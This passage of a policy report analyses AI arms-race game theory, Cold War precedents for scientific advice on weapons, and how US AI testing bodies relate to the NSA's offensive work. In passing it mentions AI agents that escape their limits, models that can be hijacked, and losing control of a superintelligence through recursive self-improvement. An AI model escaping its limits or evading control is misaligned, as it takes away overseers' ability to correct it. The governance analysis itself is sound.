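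*e* = (own safe win − rival's safe win) / (own safe win − disaster).

Suppose two governments each value their own win at 10, the other's win at 5 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 5/10, or 0.5. If tests convince both to value a disaster at −10 instead, enmity falls to 5/20, or 0.25. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 now chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. The values are invented, but the effect would have the same direction with others, because the worse a shared disaster looks, the less it matters by comparison who wins.

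Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one still, and so on. A player who starts the process gains 1, and each process started does expected damage *r* to both players.

- If *r* is 0.25, both go ahead and both are better off for it.
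- If *r* is 0.75, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both go ahead and end up worse off.
- If *r* is 1.5, going ahead hurts the player who does it, so both hold back even if they don't trust each other.

This assumes that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. But perhaps every such process would end in catastrophe or none would, so that a second adds no danger. If so, and *r* is 1.5, a player's own payoffs are as follows.

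| | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hold back | −1.5 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Both players holding back is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But a player who expects the other to go ahead does better by going ahead too, since the damage will happen anyway. Conitzer compares going ahead for this reason to lighting candles in a shared, possibly highly flammable house because the neighbour has already lit some.

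Under his payoffs, a player must be more than two-thirds sure of the rival's restraint for holding back to be the better choice. If the rival goes ahead with probability *p*, holding back has an expected payoff of −1.5*p*, which beats the −0.5 from going ahead only when *p* is below one-third. For any *r* above 1, the confidence needed is 1/*r*, so holding back takes less trust as the shared danger grows. The threshold falls to a third when *r* is 3 and to a tenth when *r* is 10.

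But both players have to know that *r* is high. Suppose a secret American test shows that *r* is 1.5 while Chinese officials still believe it is 0.25. The Chinese go ahead, and the Americans, expecting this, gain by going ahead too. The Americans would do better to share the finding, if they could get the Chinese to believe it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a leader with a narrow lead has good reason to hope that nobody finds out how narrow it is.

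### How bad would losing control have to be?

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar change. Two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Armstrong and colleagues treat a rival's victory as at worst equal to a disaster, but Roussel and colleagues let the disaster be much worse.

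Take two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the low level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use in their first example. Their formulas then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

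Trust matters only in the middle range. A smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers them, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed.

If one state has such a large lead that it would win 95% of the time when both sides make the same choice, it pauses at any value of *C*. The state behind keeps racing until *C* reaches nearly 4, because sprinting is its only real chance of winning. Good information about danger can therefore restrain the leader while its rival keeps racing, unless the rival also thinks the danger is very great.

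The 15% comes from surveys of researchers, and *C* is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues argue that people's estimate of *C* is rising, and cite polls, expert statements and the founding of the AI safety institutes in 2023. The American record since then is mixed at best. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know *C*, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. They report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for beliefs about costs and timelines. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

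*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that arises when the players see different risks of misalignment, perhaps because they have invested different amounts in safety research. A state that thinks its own AI is less likely to go wrong than its rival's has an extra reason to build it first. The US centre's finding that DeepSeek's agents were easier to hijack than American ones could have this effect if an official took it as proof that the safer country must win. A finding about danger supports restraint only if it applies to both countries' models.

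### Seeing whether the rival has stopped

Even if two governments agree about the danger, each needs to know what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that know how the risk grows as the leading firm's technology advances. Either firm can stop, but it can't restart. If each can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress is no longer worth the added risk.

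One of their examples gives this point as a formula:

latest stopping time = (1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀].

Here λ₀ is the danger at the start and κ is how fast it grows. β is how quickly a firm's prize grows with its own technology, and γ is how strongly a lead increases its share of the market. With the paper's values (λ₀ = 0.2, κ = 0.4, β = 0.3 and γ = 1), the firms stop by time 3.5. If λ₀ doubles, they stop by 1.7. If γ doubles instead, they continue until as late as 4.7.

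This restraint can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone falls behind while its rival keeps raising the risk, so there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Restraint can also fail if each firm suspects the other is the kind that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, there are equilibria in which both stop at once and others in which they race to disaster. Faster detection can backfire at this level of trust, unless it is very fast, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

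In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the main type they study is for both firms to race. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up, is. At levels of danger in between, either can happen.

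The model's simplest case, in which the yearly risk is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety, gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves half as fast. Two firms that start level with safety research do better by pacing if the risk of disaster from racing is more than 5% a year. At 6%, they may still race if each expects the other to.

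Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, since a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Government testers only partly solve this problem, since they see some of their own country's unreleased models but not those of a rival country. The rival country's government also has no reason to trust their reports.

### What real testers would change

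The models examined here compare a world in which everyone knows the danger is low with one in which everyone knows it is high. None of them includes a player who starts out unsure of the danger and then learns about it from a test. Testing bodies exist because the danger is uncertain, so the models can show why a finding might matter but not how a government would respond to it.

A single evaluation also tends to show both how dangerous a model is and how it ranks against others, as the US centre's report on GLM-5.2 did. The British Zero Energy results gave every country a warning about its networks and a measure of how good American models had become. In Armstrong's terms, a report like this changes both *D* and *e*, and the effects could cancel out. The October advice on AI agents that escape their limits is nearly an exception, since it describes a shared danger without ranking anyone.

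Testers can't supply a figure for Conitzer's *r* or Roussel's *C* either. They can count how often a model takes over a network, but that doesn't measure the expected damage from losing control of a more powerful one. Conitzer thinks nobody understands that danger yet. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from repairing cyber weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI. He suspects the members were imagining quite different outcomes. If he is right, two rival governments will find it even harder to agree on what the danger is than these specialists did.

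These models also treat each state as a single player with one set of beliefs. Roussel and colleagues concede that people inside a country play their own games, such as trying to win the next election. A finding like Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability can alarm one agency, such as the Treasury, and attract another, such as the NSA. The outcome then depends on which agency has authority. Companies are players too, and extra players usually make a race more dangerous when capabilities are public. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with enmity at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

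Finally, the models assume that players believe what they learn. A Chinese official who hears from Washington that the next generation of AI is too dangerous to build may suspect an attempt to protect America's lead. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that states face a problem of trust and need a mutual understanding of the dangers. A government can't create that understanding with reports it keeps secret. American practice since June 2026 looks close to the worst combination, because the US centre has published a comparison with a Chinese model but little about the dangers of American ones. Chinese officials can read how far behind the US government thinks they are, but they have to guess what worries American testers about American models.

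## What scientific advice changed in nuclear and biological weapons policy

A formal model can assume that two states know a fact and calculate what each should do next. During the Cold War, real governments learned about new weapons from scientists and intelligence analysts, and leaders weighed what they heard against the wishes of generals, legislators and allies. Five cases show how widely the results varied, including one in which scientists helped to hide the weapons.

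### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American advisers proposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission asked its panel of outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to start it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the panel.

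The scientists thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Its main fuel was cheap, so the only limit on its size was the difficulty of delivering it.

None of the eight members present supported the crash programme. Six wanted the United States to commit to never building the bomb. They argued that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage, that American work on it would not deter the Soviet Union, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. In the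 same report, the members asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

The commissioners sent the question and the panel's advice to President Truman, according to their memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by advising on strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The chiefs were sure the Soviet Union would pursue the weapon and wanted the United States to build it first.

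Truman had asked three officials to advise him, including the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who agreed with the scientists. But Defense Secretary Louis Johnson sent the chiefs' paper straight to the president. By the time the three men met Truman on 31 January 1950, he had already decided, and the meeting lasted seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press. That day Truman announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

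In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was used against him. In an extract in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer asks whether the statement he had signed opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer answers. "It opposed the program." Any scientist who followed the case could see that they might lose their own clearance for giving unwelcome advice.

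*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) warns against relying too heavily on that hearing, because it makes the scientists look like two fixed camps. Oppenheimer and Fermi both supported work on the bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in autumn 1949. A president who had asked the same experts in 1948 would therefore have heard the opposite of their 1949 advice. Edward Teller was the most consistent, and wanted the bomb throughout.

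The panel's advice did not stop the hydrogen bomb, but it may still have been good. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, concludes in his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the scientists appear to have been basically correct. They had doubted that the Soviet Union would produce such a weapon within a decade. The Soviet Union tested one in 1955, six years after the panel's advice, but nobody can know what it would have done if the United States had held back.

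### The missile gap

In 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 intercontinental missiles ready on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

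A CIA (1975) essay describes the whole dispute as an information gap, which reconnaissance satellite photographs, spies and intercepted messages closed in late 1961. Analysts had learned from the Soviet test ranges what launch sites looked like, so they could search for the same layout elsewhere. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where such sites were most likely, and concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

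The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and kept his estimate at about 50. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), another text of the same document, gives four reasons for his view. One was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a large missile force, an argument that photographs could not disprove.

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written two days after the estimate, proposed increasing the number of US intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in mid-1961 to 1,887 by mid-1967. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted enough missiles to survive a Soviet attack and then hit military targets as well as cities, and to hedge against a later Soviet build-up. His draft still credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers.

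The armed services had asked for 3,569 missiles. McNamara calculated that this force would destroy no more Soviet urban industry than his smaller one but would cost about $10 billion more over five years. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race. General LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that the reductions were not justified. LeMay was responding to a proposal McNamara had sent out on 29 August, before the new estimate, so McNamara's argument about diminishing returns probably did more to hold the services back than the final intelligence figure.

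By November, most of Kennedy's advisers thought even McNamara's force was larger than military needs justified, especially given the new estimate. They explained their doubts in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, which someone else probably wrote, since it refers to General Taylor in the third person. They worried that the build-up might provoke a Soviet one, and noted a widespread public belief that security required "ever-increasing strategic missile forces". Yet the request under discussion for 1963 was still the September draft's 100 fixed Minuteman missiles, on top of 600 already on order.

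In his history of the build-up, Desmond Ball points to programmes Kennedy inherited and to the politics of the missile gap, which Kennedy had campaigned on, according to the University of California Press. Good evidence changed what officials believed within months, but it had little effect on orders that factories, generals and voters already expected. The Soviet force did grow later, and an estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, near the bottom of the range McNamara had expected.

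### The test ban

In spring 1958, just after the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a halt to testing would be greatly to America's technical advantage, because it would preserve a lead the country would otherwise lose. Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to have experts determine whether secret tests could be detected.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, recalls that Americans, British, French and Canadians sat as one team opposite four delegations from the Soviet bloc. The experts agreed that a worldwide network of about 180 control posts could work. Underground tests were the hardest problem, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake. The experts estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on land would produce signals they couldn't distinguish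 from a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each unidentified event, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The experts had measurements from only one underground explosion, of 1.7 kilotons.

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October. That autumn the United States set off more underground explosions, and Eisenhower's scientists found that the Geneva conclusions about such tests needed substantial revision. They said so publicly in January 1959, which gave opponents of a ban a strong argument. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a historical study, finds that by 1959 political aims were influencing both sides' scientific arguments. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* describes how the US government responded by following the advice of a panel of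 seismologists and funding Vela Uniform, a large research programme to improve the science.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because negotiators thought seismologists couldn't detect enough underground tests. Richards and Zavales trace the technical disputes behind that exemption in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next 30 years. Measurements of those tests showed that seismological methods were far better than negotiators had believed, and by the late 1960s the methods met the standard governments had wanted in 1963.

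Scientists were unusually well placed in this case. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a book on the test ban talks, includes their new base in the White House in its account of how the talks came about. They could tell leaders which tests could be detected from a distance, and that largely determined what the treaty covered. But the treaty also depended on the Cuban missile crisis, which made both leaders want one. Seismology improved too late for the treaty to ban underground tests, which is a reason to start research on verifying AI agreements before any government asks for it.

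### American germ weapons and Biopreparat

By the late 1960s the United States had a biological weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the programme had just produced usable weapons, after 25 years of effort, when President Nixon ended it.

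Nixon's government began a review in May 1969 that drew on the Joint Chiefs, the president's science advisers, Pentagon analysts and the State Department. The biologist Matthew Meselson also gave studies of his own to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says these studies showed that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

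Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, remained in dispute until he added them to the ban in February 1970. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued defensive research.

Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him alone with the toxin decision. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) says Tucker and Mahan attribute the wider renunciation to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The Vietnam War had made the public more hostile to germ warfare. Documents in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the US ambassador to the United Nations was also warning that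 his delegation would be in difficulty without a settled policy. Nixon also gave up little, because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little need for another way to kill civilians on a large scale.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was then starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leading Soviet biologists had encouraged the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, had urged the country's leaders to apply the new genetics to weapons.

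Biopreparat, which ran much of the work, looked civilian but managed a top-secret effort to create germs that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. The whole programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff across civilian institutes and ministries, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

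The Soviet anti-plague service is a closer match than Biopreparat for a testing body that drifts into military work, because Soviet leaders created Biopreparat for weapons from the start. Zilinskas, an expert on biological weapons, describes how the anti-plague service belonged to the Ministry of Health and controlled real diseases, and how the state then gave it secret responsibilities for defence against germ warfare. Its scientists could still publish some of their work, and an outsider who read their papers would have found genuine public-health research and no sign of the second task. The service's military work was defensive, though, so it is not an example of a health agency making weapons.

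The American renunciation may have failed to reassure the Soviet Union partly because American agents undermined it. After 1969 they apparently spread false stories that the United States was still making germ weapons in secret, and nobody could inspect Fort Detrick to disprove them. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, suspected these stories led Soviet officials to expand anthrax production.

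### Conditions that separate the cases

The table compares the cases on four conditions. The entries under military value describe what decision-makers believed at the time.

| Case | Military value | Advisers' access to the leader | Advisers' independence | Agreement on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | High | Indirect | Partial: outside scientists on an official panel | None | Built |
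| Missile gap | High | Direct | Low: government staff | None | Large force, but half of what the services wanted |
| Test ban | Mixed: a halt might protect a lead | Direct | Partial | Yes, but hard to check underground | Partial ban |
| American germ weapons | Low | Through Kissinger | High for Meselson, mixed for the review | Not needed | Ended |
| Soviet germ weapons | High | From inside the programme | Very low | A treaty without inspections | Expanded |

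A weapon's military value fits these results best. Leaders gave up weapons they thought they could do without, but no adviser persuaded a leader to give up one he thought he needed. Access to leaders alone helped advisers less than one might expect. Lilienthal sat on Truman's committee and still lost the argument, and Kennedy built his missile force even though his staff told him directly that it was too big. A verifiable agreement mattered when both sides wanted to stop something valuable, but Nixon didn't need one to abandon a weapon of little use.

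Advisers also had more success arguing that a weapon wasn't worth having than arguing that it was too terrible to build. Meselson told Kissinger that germ weapons had limited use, and McNamara showed that extra missiles would add little. Oppenheimer's panel tried both arguments, but its description of a bomb with no limit on its destructive power probably made the weapon more attractive to the Joint Chiefs.

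The same may be true of AI. If testers prove that a model can take over a network, generals also learn that it works as a weapon, so the reliability testing that Khlaaf and Myers West demand might restrain armed forces more than evidence of dangerous capabilities would.

The independence of advisers is harder to judge from the official record. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, reviews a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard. Wilson argues that Cold War experts gained power and money by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private, a much less flattering picture than Adler's. He calls the result a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which research could continue as long as nobody fielded the product. The American limits on AI models in 2026 also fit that description,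 although nobody has shown that advisers' interests explain them.

### How the choice of cases could mislead

These five cases were chosen for their different outcomes so that the conditions could be compared. They therefore can't show how often scientific advice works. Five cases are also too few to be sure which of the four conditions made the difference.

Adding a few cases could change how influential scientists appear. In the same November 1961 memorandum, some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the Nike Zeus anti-missile system would stop missiles equipped with decoys, and his science adviser questioned the Skybolt air-launched missile. The United States deployed neither. Scientists would look influential if the list held only weapons that engineers expected to work badly, and powerless if it held only weapons that worked and that a rival was also building.

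Four of the five cases are mainly about American decisions, because the United States has declassified far more than the Soviet Union or China. Even American records document dramatic quarrels in detail but not an adviser talking an official out of an idea over lunch, which probably makes quiet restraint look rarer than it was. The cases also leave out successful deception, because historians can study only the secret programmes that came to light.

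### Gibbons's objection

Nuclear history may also be a poor guide to AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison has prevailed over dozens of others and is now misdirecting AI policy. She cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, since it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a launched weapon, which kills directly, a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear policy has no counterpart to releasing a powerful technology for anyone to use and improve.

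All five cases are weaker guides to AI policy because private companies own the models. Truman, Kennedy and Nixon were deciding about weapons their own government would own, so a refusal would have stopped them in the United States. A president who wants to stop an AI model has to persuade or compel a company, as the Trump administration did with Fable 5, and the company keeps the model afterwards. In 1949 the best-informed scientists advised the government, but in 2026 many of the best-informed work for the companies whose models they would have to criticise. Wilson's worry about advisers with private clients is therefore more serious for AI.

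AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that trained models are software, which companies profit from spreading widely. It also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the value of AI rises by degrees. The second objection has less force here because the United States already had atomic bombs when Oppenheimer's panel met, and McNamara and LeMay disagreed about how many more missiles were worth buying. A defence official who has one capable model must similarly decide whether the next is worth having.

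The comparison is most useful when the armed forces are the customer. A defense secretary can decline to field an unreliable AI system on his own authority, much as Nixon gave up germ weapons. He doesn't need the company's consent or a treaty with China.

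## Whether testing can be kept apart from military use

Soviet leaders gave the anti-plague service a military job that its published work never mentioned. The NSA, by contrast, is publicly known to both protect American systems and break into foreign ones. Those two jobs have conflicted for decades, and the agency's record is the closest guide to what might happen now that its director also decides which AI models need early testing.

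### The NSA's record

In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, an NSA method for generating random numbers. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step it takes a secret number *r* and produces its output from *rQ* and its next secret state from *rP*.

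In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points might also know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could break the method in three steps:

1. Collect about 32 bytes of output and recover *rQ*, trying roughly 65,000 possibilities for the part the method leaves out.
2. Multiply by *d*, which gives *d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*.
3. Read off the next secret state from *rP* and predict every later number.

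The NSA had supplied the points, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had kept *d*. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Outside experts who reviewed the affair advised NIST to employ enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

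A civilian agency's name on the standard had not protected the people who used it. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness only because the standard was public, and they could not inspect the classified benchmark for AI models in the same way.

After the Snowden leaks, a presidential review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive directorates, arguing that attackers and defenders study the same flaws and work better together. In 2019 it gave the defenders their own department again, the Cybersecurity Directorate, but they still reported to the same director as the hackers.

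### What the government does with a flaw

When an American agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017.

1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with a stake say whether they would disclose it.
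3. A board from ten departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA, the Treasury and Commerce, tries to agree and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council's staff.
4. If the board keeps the flaw, it looks again every year.

The board considers how many people use the software, how easily someone else could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, and also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if use of the flaw became known.

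The government has published few figures on the flaws it discloses. The intelligence agencies' first public count covered the 2023 financial year, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had considered in earlier years. The number it withholds is secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed over 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

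EternalBlue shows the harm that can follow when an agency keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA reportedly used this tool, which exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and in May North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. Many victims hadn't installed the fix, so the NSA was not the only one at fault. The agency also discloses some flaws. In 2020 it reported a serious one in Windows to Microsoft and said so publicly.

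An AI test could find more flaws than this process has ever had to handle. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that, by Anthropic's count, the first six weeks of its Mythos project found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. People had confirmed about 1,500 of the serious ones and fixed almost 100.

Suppose government testers found that many during their 30 days with a new model. A ten-member board couldn't debate each flaw, so the default rule would decide nearly every case. If all the serious flaws proved real and the NSA disclosed 91% of them, it would still keep more than 550. But if one model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a Chinese model may find it the next month, so hoarding flaws is riskier now than when the NSA kept EternalBlue secret.

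A sensible default would be for the government to report every flaw to the software's maker within days, and for agencies to request any exception. The order of June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse that could do this. But the published rules of the equities process allow confidentiality agreements with companies to restrict what the government discloses, so a contract written to protect an AI developer's secrets might stop the government from disclosing a flaw to a hospital that needs the fix.

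Britain has the same overlap, since GCHQ spies and also runs the National Cyber Security Centre, which handles cyber defence. Under GCHQ's published rules, the centre's head chairs the hardest cases. The United States could do the same without creating a new agency.

### Breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress once split an agency with conflicting jobs, the Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s a federal court had rebuked the commission for neglecting environmental reviews, and some of the government's own reactor specialists had testified to doubts about emergency cooling that regulators had discounted. The 1973 oil crisis added another reason for the split, because the government wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy.

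The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for civilian nuclear safety. It gave research, the promotion of nuclear power and the building of nuclear weapons to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Separating regulation from promotion partly worked. The new regulator could give binding orders and had its own research office, so it didn't have to rely on the promoters' claims. But it also inherited the old regulatory staff, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

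The regulator still had no authority over nuclear weapons plants. The Department of Energy both ran and regulated them, and years of contamination followed at sites such as Rocky Flats in Colorado, which the FBI raided in 1989. Congress had created a safety board for these plants in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations. So the separation was weakest at the facilities of greatest military interest, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy it for AI.

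A law can't guarantee that testing stays separate from military use. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an independent agency, but in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to name some federally funded research centres, rather than a new agency, as assessors of the government's AI evaluation standards. The centres are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they have no stake in pleasing an AI developer. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

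An assessor like this would act as a check on the third grade of redirection, in which authority moves to a security agency. If the NSA's director set a threshold that made no technical sense, a qualified assessor would have told him so in writing. The Federation accepts that the extra step takes time and money, but thinks the centres can manage it because they already have secure buildings and Pentagon contracts. Time is harder to find than money when a developer offers only 30 days.

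The assessors would be independent of OpenAI but not of the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors one of the centres on the Federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre's research can also be used in ways its staff did not intend. Around 2014 the Software Engineering Institute studied the anonymity network Tor with Pentagon money, and the FBI subpoenaed information from that work and used it to identify a suspect. A director who disliked an assessment could overrule it, and the Pentagon could name a more agreeable centre next time.

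The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered frontier models, based on what each organisation does. If partners had to run something like a power grid or a bank, it would be harder to pass an unreleased model to a company that builds hacking tools. Giving such a company early access is one way of reaching the fourth grade, active use for advantage. The rule would cost very little, but NIST would write it in consultation with the NSA, and an administration could grant exceptions.

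### A mission fixed in law

Congress has never formally authorised the US centre, so a president can rename, redirect or close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it is unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency and wants the centre to have a lasting mission, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. His bill, H.R. 9363, passed the House science committee unanimously in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

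The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would place the centre inside NIST by law, so a president couldn't move it to the NSA without going back to Congress. That would block the most open form of the third grade. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council without going through an intelligence agency.

But the bill would make the first grade permanent and do little about the others. The centre would have to support continued American leadership in AI, compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, and consult the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies. According to the text on Bill Sponsor, another House bill, H.R. 8516, includes safety as well as security in the centre's mission, but it too begins with American leadership.

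H.R. 9363 would bar any government in the United States from using the information a developer gives the centre to regulate the developer's related activities, but it wouldn't bar using that information in a cyber operation. If a test showed that a model could shut down a power station, the NSA could act on what the developer had handed over, but a safety regulator couldn't. Congress could fix this imbalance by adding one sentence to the bill.

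The bill authorises $20 million a year and lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on special pay. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million, but withdrew it until he knew the right figure. The law would expire after five years.

An administration that disliked the centre could leave the director's post empty or give the centre less money than Congress had authorised. It could also bypass the formal structure without changing the law, as the White House did when, according to the Associated Press, it asked centre officials to report to it informally.

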